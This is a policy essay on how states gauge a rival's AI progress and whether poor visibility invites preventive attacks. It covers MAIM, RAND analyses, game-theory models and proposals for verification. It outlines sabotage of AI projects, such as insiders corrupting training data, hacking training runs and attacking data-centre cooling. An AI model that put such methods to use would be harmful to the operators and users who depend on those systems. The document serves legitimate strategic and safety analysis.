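Physical signs are best at showing what a country could not do. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a site using 150 megawatts can run no more than about 100,000 chips. But the site's power use does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Relying on factory floor space, American analysts once overestimated Soviet bomber production and underestimated China's ability to enrich uranium.

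An outsider who counts a rival's chips can miss gains in training efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured these gains by training small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed only about 1/44 of the computing needed for the same result in 2019. The experiments used less than a millionth of the computing in the largest training runs, so the gains at full scale may be different.

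Spending and papers do not even put the two leading countries in the same order. Caixin Global (2026) reports figures from Stanford University's AI Index that show the United States ahead in private investment, at $285.9 billion, and in notable models, by 50 to 30. China leads in publications, with 41% of the top papers. A company's size is not a safe guide either. The Chinese developer Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. Yet CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in 2026. (Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing can run them.)

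The number of researchers a rival employs is also becoming a less informative sign of its progress. *When AI builds itself*, from the leading American developer Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers were contributing about eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Tests of released models are the most direct evidence, but they soon stop being useful. Stanford HAI (2026) finds that models take only months to master tests that were meant to stay hard for years. Once two models both score near the maximum, a test cannot show which is better. States may also mislead on purpose. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force, whereas AI Frontiers expects a state to play down its AI progress to avoid sabotage.

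### DeepSeek and Kimi

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones but cost much less to develop. Few people had heard of DeepSeek, and American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value on the news (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A commentator quoted in AI Frontiers took this as a sign that American intelligence had given no warning. That is plausible, though officials can also overlook warnings.

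DeepSeek published a detailed report on the model underlying R1 a month before releasing R1, so secrecy does not explain why R1 surprised outsiders. They seem not to have expected a company with limited access to advanced chips to do so well. Some then overreacted. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models later in 2025 and found that they lagged behind the best American ones.

Much the same happened in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Kimi beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. But *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (The Decoder) reports that it was far behind the leading American models when British and American government testers tried it on offensive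 hacking. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that China's lag might reach nine months.

Within five months, the gap reported in headlines went from none to possibly nine months. China's position may have changed in that time, but the choice of test probably accounts for much of the difference.

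### How many months behind

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on nine benchmarks, two of which used questions that developers had not seen. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models only four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI also finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country.

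Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure the gap. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Suppose that American models score 140 in January and 146 in May, and that a Chinese model scores 145 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind the January model, which it beats, and four months behind the May model, which it nearly matches. A straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of just under five months. The blogger prefers fitted trend lines, which are less sensitive to the date of any one release, though the result depends on which models the analyst includes.

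Other analysts express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The AI Index gave 2.7% in April, and the state newspaper China Daily gave about 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

A percentage gap between two models' scores can mean very little. In March 2026 the ranking site Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, gave Anthropic's best model 1,503 points and Alibaba's 1,449. Alibaba's score was 3.6% lower, but the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 2.2% without changing the models. By the standard formula for such ratings, a 54-point lead means voters prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time.

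### Models that outsiders never see

All these estimates compare released models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. They had struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

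The sources were anonymous and gave no figure for the lead, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. In August Anthropic had also disclosed an internal "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it.

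Some hidden models are not far ahead of public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, compares Model 2 and an early version of another internal model with public Anthropic models of the same dates. Their scores differed by about 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the current rate.

When companies keep models unreleased, the gap between rivals' public models can move in the opposite direction from the true gap. Suppose Chinese public models are seven months behind American public ones, and American companies have internal models three months ahead of their public ones. If Chinese companies are holding nothing back, the true gap is ten months. If American companies then stopped releasing their best models, Chinese public models would seem to catch up even while the true gap grew. Chinese officials who relied on public models might then be badly surprised by the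 size of the American lead.

Outsiders also don't see the full ability of the models they can use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

Each side has advantages in learning more about the other's AI than public releases show. AI Frontiers calls security at American labs shockingly lax, so Chinese spies may know much more than the public. Chinese labs are probably harder to infiltrate, but they publish more of their models. American intelligence also has many companies to watch. Gul counts three leading developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

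### Disagreement among those with inside data

Even a perfect spy in an AI company might not learn how fast it was progressing. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, its loss over *N* pieces is

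*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's tests of 13 models on a sample of the company's own code. They did the analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

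gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, the LessWrong commenter argues, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is a delayed correction, and anyone who extrapolated from it would forecast too much growth. German leaders may have made a similar mistake about Russia in 1912, when part of its apparent rise was their own late correction.

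The measure also has flaws. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. Other companies use different data and split text differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A spy who stole only the loss figures would have missed a large advance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's loss curve in December and noted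 the same limitation.

Broader capability indices show no sharp break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this gap, METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four public measures, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The fourth measure rose at a constant rate.

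In October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress and that its internal capability index had risen steadily. The two companies measured different things and may also have been progressing at different rates. But a government with a source in only one of them could easily have mistaken that company's trend for the industry's.

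### What embedded evaluators reveal

Some outsiders now work inside AI companies. From August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and a private version of Anthropic's risk report, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access to them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

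Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

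*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread begun in 2024, suggests a reason for the lower figure. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic went through the same acceleration a year later, and the leading edge of the industry sped up only once. METR itself estimates that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration by October, but stresses that the estimate is subjective.

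The public cannot settle the argument, because it has seen only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. Rival governments would want the same information, but they receive only the public version.

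A company's public account of its progress can be more reassuring than its private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

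In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each examine an agreed subject and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A foreign government can read what these groups publish but cannot verify much of it.

### From capability to military power

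A declining state must judge both how capable a rival's AI will become and what that capability would do for the rival's armed forces. MAIM's proponents expect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, to bring superior cyber weapons, drones and missile defences, and perhaps a "strategic monopoly" on power, but nobody has yet been able to observe whether it would.

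Kimi K3 shows that even today's general scores are a poor guide to particular military uses. It rivalled the best American models at some kinds of programming but was much weaker at breaking into computer systems. CAISI based its hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wide. Disabling a defended military network is also much harder than completing those tasks. Armed forces need time to build new AI into their weapons and plans, so a country with a slightly older model could be ahead in practice.

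Uncertainty about military effects can matter more than uncertainty about technical progress. Suppose a government expects its rival to gain an AI lead of six to twelve months, and believes that each month would raise the rival's chance of winning a war by zero to 3 percentage points. The power shift could then be anywhere from zero to 36 points. If spies established that the lead would be exactly six months, the shift could still be anywhere from zero to 18 points, which could fall above or below the 15-point threshold for war in the original worked example. If the government instead learned that each month would add 1 point, the shift would be 6 to 12 points. That is below the threshold, so the government would have no reason to attack, even without knowing how long the lead would be.

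## Whether poor visibility makes attacks on AI programmes more likely

A government that cannot see how far a rival's AI has advanced might attack because it fears the worst, or hold back because it knows too little to justify a war. Analysts have made both arguments since 2025, usually about the United States and China. They rely on models, exercises and comparisons with nuclear weapons, because no government has openly attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it from advancing. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States.

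### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a counterpart to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. They reason that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI. If it does, it could dominate them, and if it doesn't, the AI could endanger everyone. They conclude that other states will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that a state that expects this has little reason to start.

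The trigger for an attack is a bid for sole dominance through AI. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define as AI research and development that AI systems carry out entirely on their own. Such systems might improve their successors so quickly that a lead of a few months would become unbeatable.

The proposed escalation ladder begins with espionage. A state would then turn to covert sabotage, such as using insiders to corrupt training data or hacking the training process so that the finished model performs badly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, physical attacks on data centres and power plants, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

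"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no state could protect a large AI project from sabotage in time. Burying a huge data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, hackers and disloyal staff could damage it. The paper concludes that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI powers, even if no government adopts it as a policy.

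Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that states threaten to stop an AI project before it can do harm, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption, although strictly speaking it is prevention.

The threat works only if the rival's project is visible, as in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, object that it might fail even then, because a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. The more valuable leaders believe superintelligence to be, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter them. In the earlier worked example, a weapons programme cost 4 and gained 10, and a 60% chance of detection was enough to deter it. If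 success were worth 100 for the same cost, the chance would have to be at least 96%.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and by refusing inspections it would reveal its hostile intentions. The second claim is doubtful, since Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s was poor evidence of a weapons programme.

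### The missing threshold

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. AI development has no comparable event. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that superintelligence has no discrete threshold. If the United States reached superintelligence a week before China, it would not automatically become supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap between the two countries' abilities. A government would therefore have to estimate both its rival's progress and its own, while both are changing.

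MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) discusses a similar difficulty in a 2023 proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He called for an international halt to frontier AI development and said that the signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The proposal assumed that outsiders could detect a certain level of progress and that stopping a project at that level would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

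In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", resulting in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

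Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help, is a usable red line, and that sabotage is clearly warranted if a rival state is running one. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems interested in finding out exactly where that line is. States could start with vague red lines and clarify them in talks, or use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

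The comparison with cyberattacks is weak, however, because a country notices when its power grid fails, while a recursion would take place inside a rival's company. A vague threat is much less useful against conduct that outsiders may miss than against conduct that everyone can see. Even insiders might disagree about when a recursion had begun. METR's evaluators at Anthropic could give only a subjective estimate of AI's contribution. AI's share of the research will probably rise gradually, so the shift to full automation may have no clear date.

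Covert sabotage is also a poor way to warn a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because the results of training are hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a developer that blames its own software for a failure receives no warning, and one that wrongly suspects sabotage may retaliate for an ordinary fault.

The critics and defenders of MAIM also disagree about how much time states would have to act. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They add that if a recursion proved too fast, states that had agreed to inspections could set an earlier red line to leave a wider margin of safety.

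Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but threatening to sabotage AI projects could make visibility worse by giving developers a reason to hide their progress. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such threats to improve visibility, because threatened states would accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. Iraq offers evidence for both views, since it hid its nuclear work after the Osirak raid but readmitted inspectors in 2002 under threat of invasion.

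### RAND's assessment of the risk of war

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, use research on preventive war to judge how likely AI is to cause such a war. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. After examining three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

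*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the framework's four variables: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of different preventive measures, the cost of those measures, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

Poor visibility affects the four variables differently. It widens the range of power shifts that leaders have to consider. It also makes an attack less likely to succeed, since planners may not know where the most important computers, files and people are. How much the attacker would lose depends more on the rival's ability to retaliate, which governments can judge better. Whether conflict seems inevitable depends on the rival's intentions, which better information about its AI might do little to clarify.

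Burdette and Demelash expect the danger of an attack to be greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that these changes will come quickly, and that the first state to get AGI will keep its lead. These are mainly beliefs about the technology, so a government with a perfect view of its rival's laboratories could still get them wrong. Clark notes that, as a result, teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely.

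A plausible reason for the finding about monopolies is that a state with AGI would know what it could do and might have new weapons that made an attack less risky, whereas a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly would have to act earlier, on a forecast. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly, when it had few bombs and expected the monopoly to last. A state with AGI might be better armed and more worried about losing its lead.

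*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the president in an AI crisis. In each of six runs, participants first read intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. They then learned that a leading American company had crossed what it called the threshold of AGI and wanted government support.

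The participants knew what China intended but not whether it could succeed, which was roughly the reverse of the problem with Iran. They also had to judge whether the American company's claim was true, so the government lacked a clear picture of AI development at home as well. Participants who believed that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China, even if the United States lost some of its advantage. People who read the same reports gave different advice, which supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on beliefs, although an exercise is weak evidence of what real leaders would do.

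Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage should make actual sabotage rare. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. In his first game-theory model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but both choose to sabotage each other. The rivalry becomes less stable when he adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes dangers that threaten both countries and build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

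Better visibility would not necessarily end the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that two countries have the same information about AGI's benefits and risks. They still tend to speed up development when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, although both might be better off if they slowed down together.

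### When knowing a rival's progress is dangerous

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a draft from the research centre GovAI, Emery, Park and Trager ask whether competitors take more risks when they can see each other's progress. In their model, two firms or states race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability *x*, drawn at random from the same range, and chooses how much effort *z* to put into safety. This effort slows it down, so its performance is *x* − *z*. The less effort the two put into safety, the greater the chance of a disaster that harms both.

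The model compares three situations. In the first, neither competitor knows any capability, even its own. In the second, each knows only its own, and in the third, each knows both. The results depend on how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Under one standard rule, a competitor with a lead of *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is about 52% if *m* is 1, but more than 99% if *m* is 50.

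Competitors race less hard if they discover that they are far apart, which makes a disaster less likely, but they cut corners on safety to win if they discover that they are close. The second effect is stronger when a small lead is nearly decisive, so it is then safer for each side to know only its own capability. When luck matters more, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman emphasised the danger of public knowledge in 2016, but in their model even the smallest lead guaranteed victory.

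Emery and colleagues also use the Manhattan Project to show how ignorance of a rival's progress can encourage risk-taking. By their account, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay while scientists made more calculations. The project went ahead partly because the government did not know how close Germany was to a bomb.

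The disasters in the model are accidents, so it does not directly predict attacks. In the model, a competitor that learns it is hopelessly behind may stop racing, which reduces the risk of an accident. But when war is possible, learning this may increase the danger, because the state may expect its rival to dominate it and so have a reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

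### How doubt affects the decision to attack

Doubt about a rival's strength can make war more likely even if neither side raises a false alarm. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that two states find it harder to reach a settlement when they disagree about their relative strength. The author expects this problem to grow as companies keep their best models internal for longer, but thinks that spies in the leading project could provide a decent picture of its abilities and plans.

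Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether uncertainty is the main danger. Sarah Kreps argues that it is, citing the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She thinks a fast race might be safer than a slow one if governments could follow each other's progress. Miles Brundage considers speed itself dangerous because it leads competitors to neglect safety.

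Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments and companies could see enough of one another's test results and signs of computing power to follow each other's progress, but a fast race might give them more reason to hide both. Better information about a rival also does not always reduce the danger of attack. In 1961 the discovery that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles helped make an American first strike seem feasible.

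RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* recognises that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on how leaders treat a poor estimate. The earlier illustration of the selection effect assumed a true power shift of 0.10 and a threshold for war of 0.15. Leaders who took one estimate at face value went to war by mistake about 16% of the time. If poorer visibility doubles the standard deviation of their estimates to 0.10, that share rises to about 31%.

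Leaders who make the Bayesian correction do the opposite. With the better estimates, they attack only when the estimated shift is above 0.20, and do so by mistake about 2% of the time. With the poorer estimates, they wait for an estimate above 0.35 and attack by mistake less than 1% of the time. But they also miss more real dangers. If the true shift were 0.20, they would attack only about 7% of the time, compared with 50% when visibility was better.

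In theory, then, poor visibility makes credulous leaders more likely to attack and careful leaders less likely. But to correct their estimates, careful leaders need some idea of how large such power shifts usually are, and nobody has a record of past AI breakthroughs from which to calculate an average. They would have to rely on their general beliefs about AI, which may be no more accurate than their estimates of the rival.

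Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on the attacker's own losses from it. In the worked example in which a hidden programme would cause a loss of 10, a cyberattack that lost the attacker 0.5 would be worthwhile at a 5% chance of such a programme, while a missile strike that lost it 8 would require an 80% chance. A government that put the chance at 30% would choose the cyberattack but not the missiles. Poor visibility is therefore more likely to lead to covert sabotage than to open war, although sabotage could start a war if the victim discovered it.

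Nuclear weapons make open war more dangerous. James Fearon, whose 1995 analysis underlies the basic condition for preventive war, argues in Kreps and colleagues' volume that AGI is unlikely to end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another. An attacker could not test a plan for destroying a whole nuclear arsenal, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion, so it would have less reason to attack beforehand. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe. Leaders who wrongly feared that a rival would soon be able to disarm them might still attack.

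### Preparing for a rival's breakthrough

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive a rival's advances by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

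Such preparation would make forecasts less important, because a government that could withstand a surprise would risk less by waiting for better evidence. If preparation cut the loss in the worked example from 10 to 5, a missile strike that itself caused a loss of 8 would never be worthwhile, even if the government was certain of the danger.

Resilience is also central to Mazarr's alternative to MAIM. He also wants better intelligence, enough investment to keep up with rivals, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that promises alone would not be enough. Much of his argument depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. He notes that Chinese experts mostly seem to view the competition as gradual. Evidence that progress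 sped up in 2026 makes his forecast less certain, but armed forces would still need time to turn better models into usable weapons.

Protecting AI programmes from attack may also make them less visible to rivals. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry, and Burdette and Demelash also see a case for dispersed, hardened data centres. These measures would make an attack less likely to succeed, but would also make it harder for China to see what the United States was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, since rivals might take even rumours of such work as a sign of a bid for dominance. The disagreement is partly about whether to reassure the state that owns the data centres by protecting them, or its rivals by leaving them exposed.

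### Where the comparison with weapons programmes fails

The history of weapons programmes is still a useful guide to AI, since advanced AI depends on large, expensive sites, much as nuclear weapons depend on reactors and enrichment plants. Governments can also confuse an AI programme's capability with its owner's intention, or take a lack of evidence as proof of concealment. An attack might strengthen the rival's determination, as the raid on Osirak probably did.

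Private companies lead much of AI development, whereas governments ran the nuclear programmes. Kreps warns that companies' plans may differ from their governments' and that a crisis could begin with a corporate decision. A foreign state might mistake a company's large training run for a national bid for power, and the company's own government might know too little about the run to reassure that state convincingly. Threats may also be less effective, because the people who decide to go ahead are not the people who would have to manage a war.

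A trained AI model is also much easier to copy than a uranium stockpile. A developer can store it in several places, so bombing one data centre might destroy the computers without destroying the model. Rivals can also steal it, and Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on how much they could use it. A lead is less threatening if a rival can steal it, which weakens the case for an attack. But if theft suddenly became impossible, the rival might feel a new urgency to act.

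A nuclear test marks a date by which a country clearly has a bomb, but AI has no equivalent. A government that accepted Mazarr's forecast of gradual growth, which is easier to bargain over than a sudden shift, would have less reason to attack. It would also find it harder to choose when to attack, since each new model would be only slightly more worrying than the last. A recursion would cause a sudden shift, so Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM disagree mainly about how AI will develop.

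The same AI can run a factory, write software or plan a military campaign. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast this with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and visible infrastructure. A state could give up nuclear weapons without giving up much of its economy, but it could hardly give up advanced AI so easily. An attack on a large data centre could disable hospitals, banks and other ordinary customers that relied on it.

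### Verification between states

States could reduce the danger of mistaken attacks by letting rivals check some of their activities, though each proposed method would leave different things unchecked. Hendrycks and colleagues propose observation in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other countries' territory. They also suggest tracking where chips are and inspecting data centres. Kreps adds auditing hardware, measuring energy use and publishing test results. Vaynman and Volpe would try to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

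| Method | What it could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Overflights and satellites | Where large data centres are and how fast they are growing | What the computers are doing |
| Chip tracking | Where registered chips are | Smuggled chips, or the work that registered ones do |
| Energy measurements | How hard a site is working | The quality of the training methods |
| Shared test results | The least that a submitted model can do | Models held back, or abilities a developer has hidden |
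| Human inspection | The equipment and records at a declared site | Work at undeclared sites |
| AI inspection | Whether a declared site obeys an agreed limit | Undeclared sites, or tampering with the inspecting system |
| Marks on military AI | Which systems a state declares to be military | Civilian systems that armed forces could adopt |

The methods would work best together. Satellites might find a site that a state had not declared, and inspectors could then ask to see it. But most of these checks depend on counting or locating hardware, and this information becomes less useful as training methods improve. At the average rate of improvement that Patel and Han measured in small experiments, a state that hid a tenth of its chips could, in less than four years, use them to match the capacity that all its chips have today.

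Inspections could also help an attacker, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control. The problem is especially severe under MAIM, because the inspectors would come from a state that had threatened to sabotage the site. They might learn how its cooling works, which staff have access and where its security is weak. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because effective monitoring would expose both military and economic secrets.

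Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could avoid this trade-off. A system would examine a site's code and commands but report only whether the developer had obeyed the agreed rules, so it could protect secrets that a human inspector might leak. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Both governments would need to trust the system's design, be sure that nobody had altered it, and agree in advance on what counted as a dangerous project. The missing threshold would therefore still be a problem, since a system cannot check compliance with a limit that the governments have not defined.

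Another proposal is joint off-switches, which would let states halt dangerous projects together instead of attacking them. A state that could use a switch alone could blackmail the other or shut down its project by mistake, but requiring both states' consent would make the switch useless against a state that refused to stop.

As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards for military AI, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. The scheme would be less intrusive than a limit on AI itself, but it would address a narrower fear. A rival could learn from it which systems an army had declared, but not whether a company was about to build a civilian system powerful enough to change the military balance.
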